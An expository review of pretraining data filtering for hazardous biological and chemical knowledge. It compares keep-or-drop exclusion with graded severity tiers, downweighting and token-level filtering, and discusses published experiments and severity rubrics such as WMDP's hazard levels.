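# Graded hazard tiers and downweighting versus binary exclusion of pretraining documents

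## Keep, drop and the options between them

Pretraining data filtering removes documents from the text a language model first learns from, so that the finished model lacks some body of knowledge. This text, the pretraining corpus, can contain hundreds of millions of documents, and the model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict each next fragment of them. Later training teaches the model to hold a conversation and refuse certain requests, but it leaves most of that knowledge in place, and a clever prompt or further training can draw it out. Developers worried about biological or chemical weapons therefore have a reason to remove the most dangerous material before pretraining.

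Some developers already filter harmful content from their pretraining data. OpenAI's model card for an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), quoted in Fortune (2025), mentions filtering for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists several developers who mention such filtering in public, but none of them gives precise details of what it removed, by what method, or how much.

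The usual filter uses binary exclusion, which either keeps a document or removes it. This is a blunt way to treat biology because so much of the subject is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge helps vaccine research and could help an attack. A graded scheme sorts documents into tiers by how much harm they could enable. It might remove only the top tier and treat the others more mildly, for example by showing them to the model less often or rewriting them.

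### Scores and thresholds

Nobody can read a whole corpus, so developers use a classifier, a small model that scores each document. The score is usually an estimate of the probability that the document belongs to a class the developer has described. The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it.

Running even a small classifier on every document takes a lot of computation at this scale, so O'Brien and colleagues run a keyword search first. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. Around 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and stay in with no further check. The rest go to the classifier, which gives each a probability, and the pipeline keeps or drops each document depending on which side of a threshold its probability falls. The whole pipeline adds less than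 1% to the computation that training needs.

A threshold can be a share of the corpus instead of a probability. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) rank documents by how medical they are and remove the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the corpus is gone. Removing documents also does not have to shorten training. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with and without filtering at Anthropic. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

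The forget domain is what the developer wants the model to lack, and the retain domain is what it should keep. The parts of the retain domain closest to the forget domain are the hardest to preserve. A filter for weapons biology will remove almost no poetry, but it may well remove some virology. Chen and colleagues therefore test their models on ordinary chemistry and biology questions as well as on prose and code.

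Most published experiments use less dangerous proxy knowledge in place of weapons knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use medicine as the forget domain and biology as the closest part of the retain domain. They chose this proxy because they could not afford to train models large enough to show measurable weapons-related ability. O'Brien and colleagues stay closer to the real subject and test on WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to hazardous knowledge but not itself hazardous. Because the material is fairly harmless, researchers can publish what they did in detail, but they must then infer from medicine, or from exam questions, what would happen with weapons knowledge.

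### Two kinds of error

In a hypothetical corpus of twelve biology texts, a classifier has scored each text. An expert has also read each one, assigned it to a domain and graded its severity from 0 (harmless) to 3 (most severe). A plain filter uses only the classifier's score.

| Invented text | Classifier score | Domain | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular history of a state bioweapons programme | 0.97 | forget | 1 |
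| Review of research on enhancing pathogens | 0.91 | forget | 2 |
| Public-health manual on outbreak response | 0.78 | retain | 0 |
| Report of an influenza vaccine trial | 0.66 | retain | 0 |
| Conference paper on changing a virus's traits | 0.55 | forget | 3 |
| Textbook chapter on the immune system | 0.43 | retain | 0 |
| Lecture notes on gene therapy | 0.37 | retain | 0 |
| Thesis chapter on how viruses adapt to new hosts | 0.31 | forget | 3 |
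| Hospital leaflet on hand-washing | 0.14 | retain | 0 |
| Article on crop breeding | 0.08 | retain | 0 |
| Field guide to garden fungi | 0.03 | retain | 0 |
| School chapter on photosynthesis | 0.01 | retain | 0 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the filter removes five texts. Two of them, the outbreak manual and the vaccine trial, are false positives, useful science that the model won't be trained on. The thesis chapter is a false negative. It belongs to the forget domain, but the filter keeps it because it scores 0.31. Precision is the share of removed texts that belong to the forget domain, here three out of five, or 60%. Recall is the share of the forget domain that the filter removes, here three out of four, or 75%.

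Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes the filter remove the thesis too, which raises recall to 100%. But it also removes the immune-system chapter and the gene-therapy notes, and precision drops to 50%. At 0.9, the filter removes only two texts, both correctly, so precision is 100% but recall is 50%.

One standard way to choose a threshold is to maximise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as Rathi and Radford did in most of their experiments. In the invented corpus, all three thresholds have an F1 score of 0.67, the highest any threshold reaches, but they leave very different corpora behind. F1 counts every text equally, so missing a thesis chapter lowers the score as much as missing a popular history. A developer who thinks one kind of error is worse than the other has to account for that separately. O'Brien and colleagues did so when they chose to err towards removing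 too much, so that as little as possible got through.

Precision and recall measure how well the filter classifies text, but developers care about what the trained model can do. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text related to medicine, whereas an ideal filter would remove text that makes a model better at medicine. Some passages that influence this ability contain no obvious medical knowledge, and many medical passages have little effect on it. The most relevant experiments therefore involve training a model on the remaining text and testing its knowledge.

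### The parts of a graded scheme

A graded scheme has three parts, which a developer has to choose separately: a severity scale, which defines what a 1 or a 3 means; cut-offs, which divide the scale into tiers; and a response for each tier. Two developers could agree on the scale but put the cut-offs in different places, or agree on the tiers but disagree about what to do with documents in the middle one.

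For the invented corpus, a scheme might set cut-offs at severity 1 and severity 3. It would keep texts of severity 0 at full weight, keep texts of severity 1 and 2 at a quarter of the usual weight, and remove the two texts of severity 3.

"Influence" can be made exact. During training, the loss on a document measures how badly the model predicted its text, and each step of training changes the model so as to reduce that loss. Give every document $d$ a weight $w(d)$, and training minimises

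$$L(\theta)=\sum_{d} w(d)\,\ell(d,\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell(d,\theta)$ for the loss on document $d$. The graded scheme above uses weights of 1, 0.25 and 0. Binary exclusion is the special case with one cut-off, two tiers, and a weight of either 0 or 1 for every document.

Giving a document a weight of 0 amounts to removing it, and this has been done in practice. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wanted a filtered model that received the same batches of data, in the same order, as the models they compared it with. They left the harmful documents in the batches and masked the loss on every token (a word or fragment of a word) in them, so the model never learned to predict that text.

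A document's weight can also be negative. Glarou and Jaggi remove the top 20% of their ranked corpus and occasionally take a training step that makes the model worse at predicting documents from the top 5%. That gives three treatments (suppress, remove, keep), which is a graded response of a sort, but the grades come from a classifier's ranking of how medical each text is, and nobody has judged how much harm each text could do.

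### Severity and confidence

The classifier's score is easily mistaken for a judgement of severity, because both are numbers and both are often called "harmfulness". Chen and colleagues write that they score the harmfulness of each document, but their scorer is a binary classifier that sorts text into harmful and not harmful, so a score of 0.9 means that a document is very probably harmful, not that it is very harmful.

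In the table, the popular history rightly scores 0.97, since it is plainly about bioweapons and full of familiar terms that the classifier can detect. It is certainly hazardous, but its severity is only 1 because it would help an attacker very little. The thesis chapter scores 0.31, perhaps because it reads like any other virology and never mentions weapons. If it does contain what the expert found there, it is among the most hazardous texts in the corpus.

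Suppose a developer sets tiers directly from the classifier's score, removing everything above 0.9, giving everything from 0.5 to 0.9 a quarter of the usual weight, and leaving the rest alone. This would remove the history, cut the vaccine trial to a quarter of its usual weight, and keep the thesis chapter at full weight. These tiers reflect the classifier's uncertainty rather than how hazardous each document is.

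Tiers based on a classifier's scores measure its confidence that a document is hazardous, not how severe the hazard is. As the classifier improves, its scores move towards 0 and 1, and the middle tier empties even though no document has become more or less dangerous. With a perfect classifier, every score is exactly 0 or 1, and the "graded" scheme becomes binary exclusion. A scheme that graded severity would keep its middle tier, because a mildly hazardous text stays mildly hazardous however confidently the classifier recognises it.

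A classifier's confidence may still provide some information about severity, because a document packed with hazardous detail may well be easier to recognise than one with a single bad paragraph. A developer would have to measure how closely confidence and severity are correlated for their classifier.

Filters outside pretraining routinely distinguish the probability of harm from its severity. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that screen responses from its Gemini models and produce one score for the probability that a response is harmful and another for the severity of the harm. A response can score high on one and low on the other. In a sample output, the probability score for dangerous content is 0.95 and the severity score is 0.43. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to another interface for these models, warns developers that blocking there depends on probability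 alone. It gives the example that a sentence about a robot punching the speaker might score as more probably unsafe than one about a robot slashing the speaker, though many readers would find the second worse.

When a model assigns a severity grade, the grade is an estimate, so a careful scheme would record both how harmful each document would be and how likely that judgement is to be right. The thesis chapter is hard to grade because its estimated severity is high but the estimate is unlikely to be right, and a single score can't record both.

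### What a developer can do with a tier

A developer can keep or remove all of a tier's documents, but there are also options in between. The simplest is downsampling, which means including only a random fraction of the documents or repeating them less often. Another is to lower the documents' loss weight, which keeps every document in the training data but makes each one change the model less.

A developer can also delay a tier by holding its documents back until late in pretraining. Another option is to confine the tier by steering what the model learns from it into a separate set of parameters, which the developer can later delete. Rathi and Radford discuss one such method, gradient routing, as an alternative to filtering.

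Tagging and rewriting change the text itself. A tag is a control token, a special symbol that marks a passage as potentially unsafe. The model learns to associate the token with such text, and the developer can later use that association to steer the model away from it. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained on tagged text still acquires the harmful knowledge. Rewriting replaces the passage with a new version. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses both methods, partly because removing passages outright risks losing valuable information. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the aim of such a rewrite as keeping useful facts while adding context that presents the material as risky or inappropriate to act on. Whether this helps depends heavily on the topic, because the facts about a historical atrocity are worth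 keeping, while the facts about a weapon may themselves be the hazard.

Some methods act on only part of a document. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions redaction as well as removal, including scrubbing sensitive personal details from the corpus. Rathi and Radford do something similar with medical knowledge, scoring individual tokens and hiding only the medical ones while keeping the rest of the text.

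### What a graded scheme has to show

Anyone who prefers tiers to a single threshold needs to show that a graded scheme keeps more useful science for the same loss of dangerous knowledge, and to justify its cut-offs.

A scientific comparison has to test a graded scheme against a binary filter with a *well-placed* threshold, because that threshold can be adjusted. Rathi and Radford varied theirs to remove from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and found that harsher filtering also did more damage to the retain domain. Chen and colleagues likewise get a different balance of safety and usefulness at each setting. A graded scheme is worth the added complexity only if it does better than a binary filter does at every threshold.

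The invented corpus shows how easily this comparison can be made unfair. The graded scheme left all eight retain texts untouched, while the plain filter lost four of them before it caught the thesis chapter. But the graded scheme used an expert's perfect judgements, and the plain filter used a mediocre classifier. With the expert's labels, the plain filter also loses none of the eight. The tiers by themselves would save only part of the history and part of the review, and that is a gain only if the model learns much less than usual from text given a quarter of the usual weight. That may not be true, because a model could pick up a fact from a handful of exposures.

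O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that drawing a precise line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit, including dual-use knowledge. They used an existing benchmark as their target instead of trying to draw such a line. A binary filter needs one cut-off, but even the small scheme for twelve texts needs two, as well as a reason for choosing 0.25.

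## What keep-or-drop filters remove and what they cost

Binary exclusion is crude, but it works well enough that a graded scheme has to improve on it. O'Brien and colleagues removed under a tenth of the documents from a corpus and trained a model on the rest. The model did no better than guessing on one version of a biology test that a model trained without filtering could partly answer, and it lost little general knowledge.

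### A strict filter and a looser one

O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from 15,231 scientific papers on biology close to weapons work. A language model extracted technical terms from each paper, then checked whether each term, on its own, was related to biological risk. The researchers also required that papers of this kind account for at least 40% of a term's occurrences in their labelled collection. The remaining terms still include a lot of everyday science, such as "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells", which all appear in a published random sample.

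On labelled test documents, the list had 98% recall and 44% precision, so more than half of the documents it flagged were false positives. In the main corpus of about 410 million web documents, 91.58% passed untouched.

The classifier is meant to keep documents that were wrongly flagged. It was trained on nearly 200,000 examples. The experts had labelled only scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some of those papers as lectures, exams and articles to teach the classifier to recognise the same knowledge in other forms. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and the pipeline removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, or about 1%.

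The researchers also tried a threshold of 0.5, at which the pipeline removed only 0.94% of the main corpus, compared with 8.42% for the keyword list alone. So the classifier rated no passage as more likely than not to be hazardous in roughly eight in nine of the documents the list caught.

The strict filter removes every document that the keyword list flags, without using the classifier. The looser filter does the same for most of training but adds the classifier during annealing, the last part of pretraining, when the learning rate falls and the data are more selective. Almost a third of the annealing data was academic text, so false positives there would remove a lot of ordinary science. The looser filter also replaces the documents it removes with others that the keyword list flagged but the classifier cleared, which keeps the share of scientific text about the same.

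### What the filtered models lost

The researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each version of the corpus and another on the unfiltered text, all for 550 billion tokens. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions in WMDP-Bio right, so they used two stricter versions of the test. The first drops the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The second hides the choices. The model rates each possible answer separately, and the one it assigns the highest probability counts as its reply. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

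| | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | 0% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Documents removed, annealing stage | 0% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Proxy questions, choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Proxy questions, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

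When the answer choices are hidden, the strict filter removes all of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, and the looser filter removes about 84%. When the choices are shown, the strict filter removes 42% of that margin and the looser filter removes half. Some of what remains is probably skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. On the 405 discarded questions, where such skill helps most, the strictly filtered model still got 49% right.

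A low score could also mean that a model isn't used to the test's format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered model and the loosely filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items. Both improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed at roughly ten, so the filtered model does seem to lack the facts.

The strict filter buys very little for its extra severity. Averaged over the two proxy tests, it scores 29.9% and the looser filter 30.4%, yet it costs 1.7 points on MMLU where the looser filter costs 0.1. Checking the keyword hits with a classifier, and putting the cleared ones back, saved useful text at almost no price in proxy knowledge. (The looser filter's apparent *gain* in general ability is harder to believe. Nearly all of it comes from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the researchers give the unfiltered model 47% in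 one table and 52% in another.)

O'Brien and colleagues test ordinary biology with the high-school and college biology sections of MMLU, and they describe the effect of filtering on general abilities as minor. They leave virology and medical genetics out of this test because those subjects overlap too much with the proxy questions, and they also leave them out of their non-biology test. This sensibly keeps the measurements separate, but it means there is no score for benign virology, which a vaccine researcher would want and which the filter is most likely to affect. A graded scheme's advantage over this filter, if it has one, would show up in benign virology.

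The ignorance was also fairly durable. The filtered models scored below the unfiltered one throughout further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of paper that the filter targets. Safeguards added after pretraining wore off quickly, even under further training on unrelated encyclopaedia text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very large in absolute terms, but they think the harder part would be getting good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to create.

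In the 2026 version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on the 80,000 documents with the highest classifier scores among those the filter had removed. The models learned less about the proxy questions from these documents than from the same quantity of expert-chosen papers. The papers had an advantage because experts wrote the questions from that collection. Still, the result fits the suspicion that a high score shows that a document is plainly about a subject, but is a weaker guide to how much a model can learn from it.

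Filtering kept the models from learning certain facts but left intact their ability to use such facts, and no choice of threshold will fix this. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered ones used it well, much as the unfiltered one did. They also suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, and does much less against tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without any particular knowledge.

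### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues directly targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and got a weaker result. They had no labelled documents, so they generated examples with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answered harmless chemistry and biology exam questions to produce the harmless text, and a version without the usual refusals produced the harmful text by answering questions from WMDP, the test family that includes WMDP-Bio.

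They then compared several ways of telling harmful documents from harmless ones. The cheapest searched for dangerous names. Another compared how well two models predicted a document, one of which had been trained on harmful text and was expected to predict similar material unusually well. The best method gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of what counts as harmful and asked it to flag documents that fit, with an F1 score of 0.96. Running Sonnet over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they scanned it with a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

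Chen and colleagues also tried adding Sonnet as a second step after the small model. Based on the F1 scores, this should have helped, but the model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the harmful questions than the model trained on the unfiltered corpus. A high F1 score on the synthetic test set was therefore poor evidence that a filter would work. The researchers guess that the filter failed because real web documents differ from the synthetic ones they had used to rank the classifiers.

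The small model alone did best, reducing accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points) at a threshold of 0.939. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the pretrained model's margin over guessing. At that setting, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or natural science. When they filtered too aggressively, performance dropped mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

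Filtering removed 2.9 points, a third of the margin. The margin was small because the unfiltered model, which the researchers call medium-sized, knew little of the material, and the filtered model kept two-thirds of that knowledge. The absence of side effects is less impressive when the main effect is this small. The threshold of 0.939 also looks very permissive compared with the 0.0105 used by O'Brien and colleagues. Scores from two different classifiers don't share a scale, but O'Brien and colleagues were plainly prepared to lose a lot of innocent text, and the other team wasn't.

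### Removing words instead of documents

When a mostly harmless document has a few hazardous lines, a document filter either keeps those lines or removes the harmless text along with them. Rathi and Radford, who use medicine as their forget domain, avoid this by filtering tokens instead of whole documents.

Labelling every token in a corpus is much harder than labelling documents, and no token labels existed. The researchers created them by applying a sparse autoencoder to another language model. This tool breaks the model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of these features at all, so that a phrase like "insert the catheter" would be filtered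 as a whole. They used these labels to train a small classifier that needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

Tokens were dropped by either *loss masking* or *removal*. Loss masking leaves the token in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal replaces the token with a placeholder, which takes it out of the input too. Loss masking keeps the surrounding sentence coherent, but the model may still learn something about medicine from the masked tokens.

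To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models at thresholds that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. They measured the loss on medical papers, which should be high, and on biology papers, which should stay low. Across the range, when the two methods raised medical loss equally, token filtering raised biology loss less. The document classifier was nevertheless more accurate on its own task, with an F1 score of 0.94 against 0.89 for the token classifier. Documents are easier to classify, but removing a whole medical document also removes the useful sentences in it.

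The advantage grows with scale. Rathi and Radford express it as a slowdown in computing. Write $L_0(C)$ for the medical loss of an unfiltered model trained with an amount of computation $C$, and $L_f(C)$ for the loss of a filtered one. They find the smaller amount $C'$ at which the unfiltered model does just as badly, and take the ratio:

$$L_0(C')=L_f(C),\qquad \text{slowdown}=\frac{C}{C'}.$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. A model trained with document filtering does about as well as an ordinary model trained with roughly one-thirtieth of the computation.

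The 7,000-fold slowdown seems to come from extending the trend line beyond the range of the trained models. The smallest models in the series have 61 million parameters, and if the training data grew in proportion to model size, as is usual for models trained this way, they used roughly 900 times less computation than the largest. The figure is best read as "thousands", which is still far larger than 30.

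Loss can also overstate how well filtering works, because masking acts on it directly, so the researchers tested their largest models on questions too. On two sets of medical exam questions, models with either kind of filtering scored around chance. Token filtering lowered scores slightly more on biology questions than on other subjects and had no visible effect on the rest of science or the humanities. When the models had to answer health questions in their own words, another model graded the answers, and those from the token-filtered models were correct far less often. Rathi and Radford report a tenfold drop in their text and a drop of up to twentyfold in a caption. Document filtering reduced correctness less.

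Further training on medical text can undo both filtering and unlearning, a treatment meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. At the largest size, the model with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned model to catch up with an unfiltered one. The model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as the unlearned model.

### Ignorance and refusal

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know what is dangerous to refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their chat models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, then testing them on new examples of both. The token-removal model refused new health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.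 The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned which requests to refuse.

The researchers' explanation is that a model trained with token removal only has to separate what it has seen from what it hasn't, which is easy. Toxic language is harder because the same words occur in harmless text, so the model has to judge how a speaker uses them. If this is right, token removal should also make it harder for a model to distinguish topics within the removed field. The filtered models could tell medicine from everything else, but they were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. Someone who removes a whole field can get blanket refusals about it, but shouldn't expect the model to treat its mild and severe parts differently.

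### A rival to the middle tier

Tiers appeal partly because so many documents are mixed. A review article may contain a page that nobody wants in the corpus and ten that everybody does, and a middle tier offers a compromise between keeping it all and deleting it all. Token filtering deals with the same article without any compromise. In symbols, it minimises

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{d}\sum_{t} m_{d,t}\,\ell_{d,t}(\theta),\qquad m_{d,t}\in\{0,1\},$$

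where $\ell_{d,t}$ is the loss on token $t$ of document $d$, and $m_{d,t}$ is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for any other.

If 250 of an article's 1,000 tokens are hazardous, a graded scheme that gives the article a weight of 0.25 trains the model on all 1,000 at a quarter of the usual strength. The model loses most of the benefit of the harmless tokens and still learns something from the hazardous ones. A token filter with perfect labels avoids both problems by keeping the 750 harmless tokens at full weight and dropping the other 250, so every decision is still keep or drop. The classifier stage used by O'Brien and colleagues also makes binary filtering more precise, though to a lesser degree. It separates documents that a keyword list would have deleted together, and it recovered most of the lost MMLU score without a middle tier.

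When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They found that setting the threshold so low that almost no medical text gets through partly solves this problem. Larger models can then relearn the harmless material from the remaining text, though performance drops across the board. They also found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse than one trained on token labels, which matters for subjects where nobody can label every word.

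Token filtering doesn't help when a single fact is dual-use. If the same sentence about how a virus enters a cell helps both a vaccine designer and an attacker, no cut within the sentence can separate the two uses. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information. They suggest withholding it from the filtered model and giving trusted users a second model that has learned it. Since token filtering can do much of what a middle tier would do for documents that mix harmful and harmless material, the case for tiers has to rest on dual-use facts.

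### Doubts from a frontier developer

All of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that worry people, and companies that train the largest models publish little about their filters. OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o, an earlier proprietary model, for its open-weight model, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). A researcher interviewed for the article complained that such companies could easily do this kind of filtering and "don't really tell you anything".

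The fullest account from inside an AI company is a 2026 post on X by Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic. He wrote that the company had looked into pretraining filters for chemical and biological weapons and decided against relying on them. He acknowledged their main advantage, which is that nobody can get dangerous knowledge out of a model that never had it, whether by tricking the model or stealing it. But removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on models' abilities in these areas, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved those results, but that success would probably have required removing a very wide range of chemistry and biology. He doubted that the reduction in risk was worth the loss to science.

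He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools instead of relying on memory. The open-book result from O'Brien and colleagues is consistent with this, at least for models that can find the right passage. Anthropic preferred to monitor the finished model's inputs and outputs with classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a way around them. Wei still saw a possible role for filtering in areas with little dual-use content.

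This seems to reverse Chen and colleagues, who had concluded from their own work at Anthropic that filtering could make models safer without making them less useful. The findings differ less than the conclusions do. Chen and colleagues removed a narrow class of text, kept the science, and lowered the harmful score by 2.9 points. Someone hoping for a real barrier could fairly call that a relatively small effect. Wei adds a claim about *broad* filtering but gave no figures for it.

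Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on the 6.9-billion-parameter models, replied with questions about missing details. He asked how much related dual-use knowledge Anthropic's models had lost for a given loss of dangerous ability. He also asked whether the filter was more careful than a simple keyword list, and whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones from nearby subjects. He wrote that in his own project, replacing the flagged text with general biology had prevented most of the damage to benign knowledge. His other questions were whether the tests used textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run the broad experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

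The question about neighbouring knowledge matters most for grading. Broad filtering may have disappointed because Anthropic's filter was crude, in which case better selection would help. Or the useful and dangerous knowledge may be largely the same, in which case a middle tier can't separate them any better than a threshold can, and a developer can only choose how much of both to give up. Wei's account is consistent with either explanation.

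O'Brien's evidence doesn't cover the kind of research help Wei was talking about. His models kept their school and college biology, and he took this as a sign that a model can have a college-level grasp of the subject without the dangerous part. Help with research is well beyond that level and beyond anything a model scoring 45% on MMLU could offer. O'Brien's answer was to split the model after pretraining. Nearly everyone would use a version that never saw the filtered text, while registered biologists would get one that was later trained on it.

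He has since become more cautious about open-weight models, where no company controls the user's access to the weights. In a comment from autumn 2026, he wrote that filtering does prevent learning but isn't enough by itself for these models, because an attacker can train the model further or give it the information directly. He worried that his earlier paper had been too optimistic and that companies were coming to treat filtering as a complete solution. His example was Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, which had reported filtering data to limit a new model's hacking ability. The results on Moonshot's private benchmarks looked weak to him.

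## Scales that grade documents by severity

A keep-or-drop filter needs only a description of what to remove, but a graded scheme also needs a scale that ranks hazardous documents by severity. Several published scales rank text, but they measure quite different things. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, grade knowledge by how close it is to a weapon. Maini and colleagues grade text by how unsuitable it is for a general audience. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, separate text that promotes a harm from text that merely discusses it. A developer who picks the wrong scale can end up with tiers that have little to do with the danger they had in mind.

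### Closeness to a weapon

The WMDP paper sorts knowledge into three hazard levels. Green is general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do or what ransomware is. Yellow covers expert-level virology and, in computing, the skills that come before vulnerability research. Red covers biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids.

Li, Pan and colleagues wanted to measure red knowledge and remove it from models, but a public test made of red questions would help attackers. So they wrote yellow questions instead, and tried to remove yellow knowledge while keeping as much green knowledge as possible. Each question concerns a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something worse. For example, research on enhancing pathogens is a precursor to developing new ones. In chemistry, where questions on a single topic can differ widely in hazard, the researchers collected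 neighbours from near the edge of the sensitive range. Other questions can cover one component of a cyberweapon. A yellow grade therefore means that the knowledge is a step away from something very dangerous, rather than moderately dangerous in itself.

The border between yellow and red depends on expert judgement. Specialists flagged questions they considered sensitive based on their own models of the risk, and the researchers dropped those immediately. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question. The researchers removed 122 sensitive biology questions in all and kept them as a private test.

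They used the private questions to check whether yellow knowledge is a fair proxy for red. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which cut one model's accuracy on the public biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. This result supports the benchmark but is less encouraging for tiers, because unlearning removed yellow and red knowledge together. It also removed a lot of introductory virology, which should count as green. A filter that works document by document might separate the levels better, but this experiment gives no evidence that it would.

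A hazard level also doesn't determine the response. The researchers ran their unlearning experiments on yellow-level knowledge in biology and computing but not in chemistry, though it was at the same level, because they weren't sure that the benefit of removing it would outweigh the damage to the models' general abilities.

### Suitability for a general audience

Maini and colleagues grade documents directly on a "safety score" from 0 to 5, where a higher score means *less* safe. Their rubric, paraphrased, is as follows.

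| Grade | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 0, safe | Respectful language and nothing unsuitable for children |
| 1, minimally unsafe | Mild swearing, mild romance, a passing reference to alcohol |
| 2, slightly unsafe | Minor insults; mild medical, legal or financial advice with no disclaimer; brief mentions of politics or religion |
| 3, moderately unsafe | Stereotypes about a group, non-graphic sexual content, moderate violence, brief mentions of weapons, crime or self-harm |
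| 4, clearly unsafe | Slurs, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, detailed advice that could cause harm, detailed references to illegal activity, encouragement of violence or self-harm |
| 5, highly unsafe | Hate speech, threats, graphic illegal sexual material, instructions for illegal or harmful acts, private information published without consent |

A text gets the highest grade for which it meets any criterion, not a sum of points, so a single aggressive slur can put a long, otherwise harmless page at grade 4.

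Most of the criteria concern whether a text would offend, disturb or mislead its readers. A few, chiefly at grades 4 and 5, concern what a reader could do with it. The scale combines offence and practical hazard in a single grade, set by whichever is higher. The rubric's worked example, a sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government, gets a 4 although it contains no information about how to overthrow one. Weapons of mass destruction appear only as an abbreviation, in a list of short reasons that a grader might attach to a score.

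This mixture also makes it hard to choose one response for a whole grade. Maini and colleagues rewrite documents at some grades and turn those at others into examples of refusal. Either response might suit a page of slurs, but grade 4 also includes detailed and dangerous medical advice, where the facts themselves are the problem.

### Discussion and promotion

Mendu and colleagues classify web pages as Safe, Topical or Toxic, separately for each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Pages unrelated to any of the five harms are Safe. A Topical page treats the harm neutrally or educationally, while a Toxic page promotes it or helps someone carry it out. For example, a tutorial on ethical hacking is Topical under illegal activities and a guide to financial fraud is Toxic. Under self-inflicted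 harm, clinical guidelines for eating disorders are Topical and a community that encourages anorexia is Toxic.

The researchers were responding to binary moderation tools, which may flag a medical article on suicide prevention because it contains the word "self-harm". They used a language model to classify three million pages from three web corpora, and found that 2.1% to 4.1% were Toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% were Topical. In FineWeb, one of these corpora, Topical pages outnumber Toxic ones by nearly three to one, so a filter that doesn't distinguish between them would remove much more discussion of harm than harmful text.

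The three classes don't form a severity scale, because Topical isn't a mild form of Toxic. A sober history of a massacre is Topical however terrible the massacre was. Mendu and colleagues want developers to remove Toxic pages and keep Topical ones, so they still propose a binary filter for pretraining, though one with a better definition of what to remove.

### Grading a whole corpus

Neither team could grade a corpus by hand, so both had a large model label a sample and then trained a smaller model to predict those labels.

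Maini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini grade a sample of web pages using the rubric and give a brief reason for each grade. They then trained a classifier on labelled text. They started from an embedding model, a small network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, and added a layer that picks one of the six grades. They report 10,000 labelled examples in their summary, but the training mix in an appendix adds up to 39,000, with 30,000 ordinary web pages and 9,000 examples from more toxic sources, including the web forum 4chan and a collection of abusive comments.

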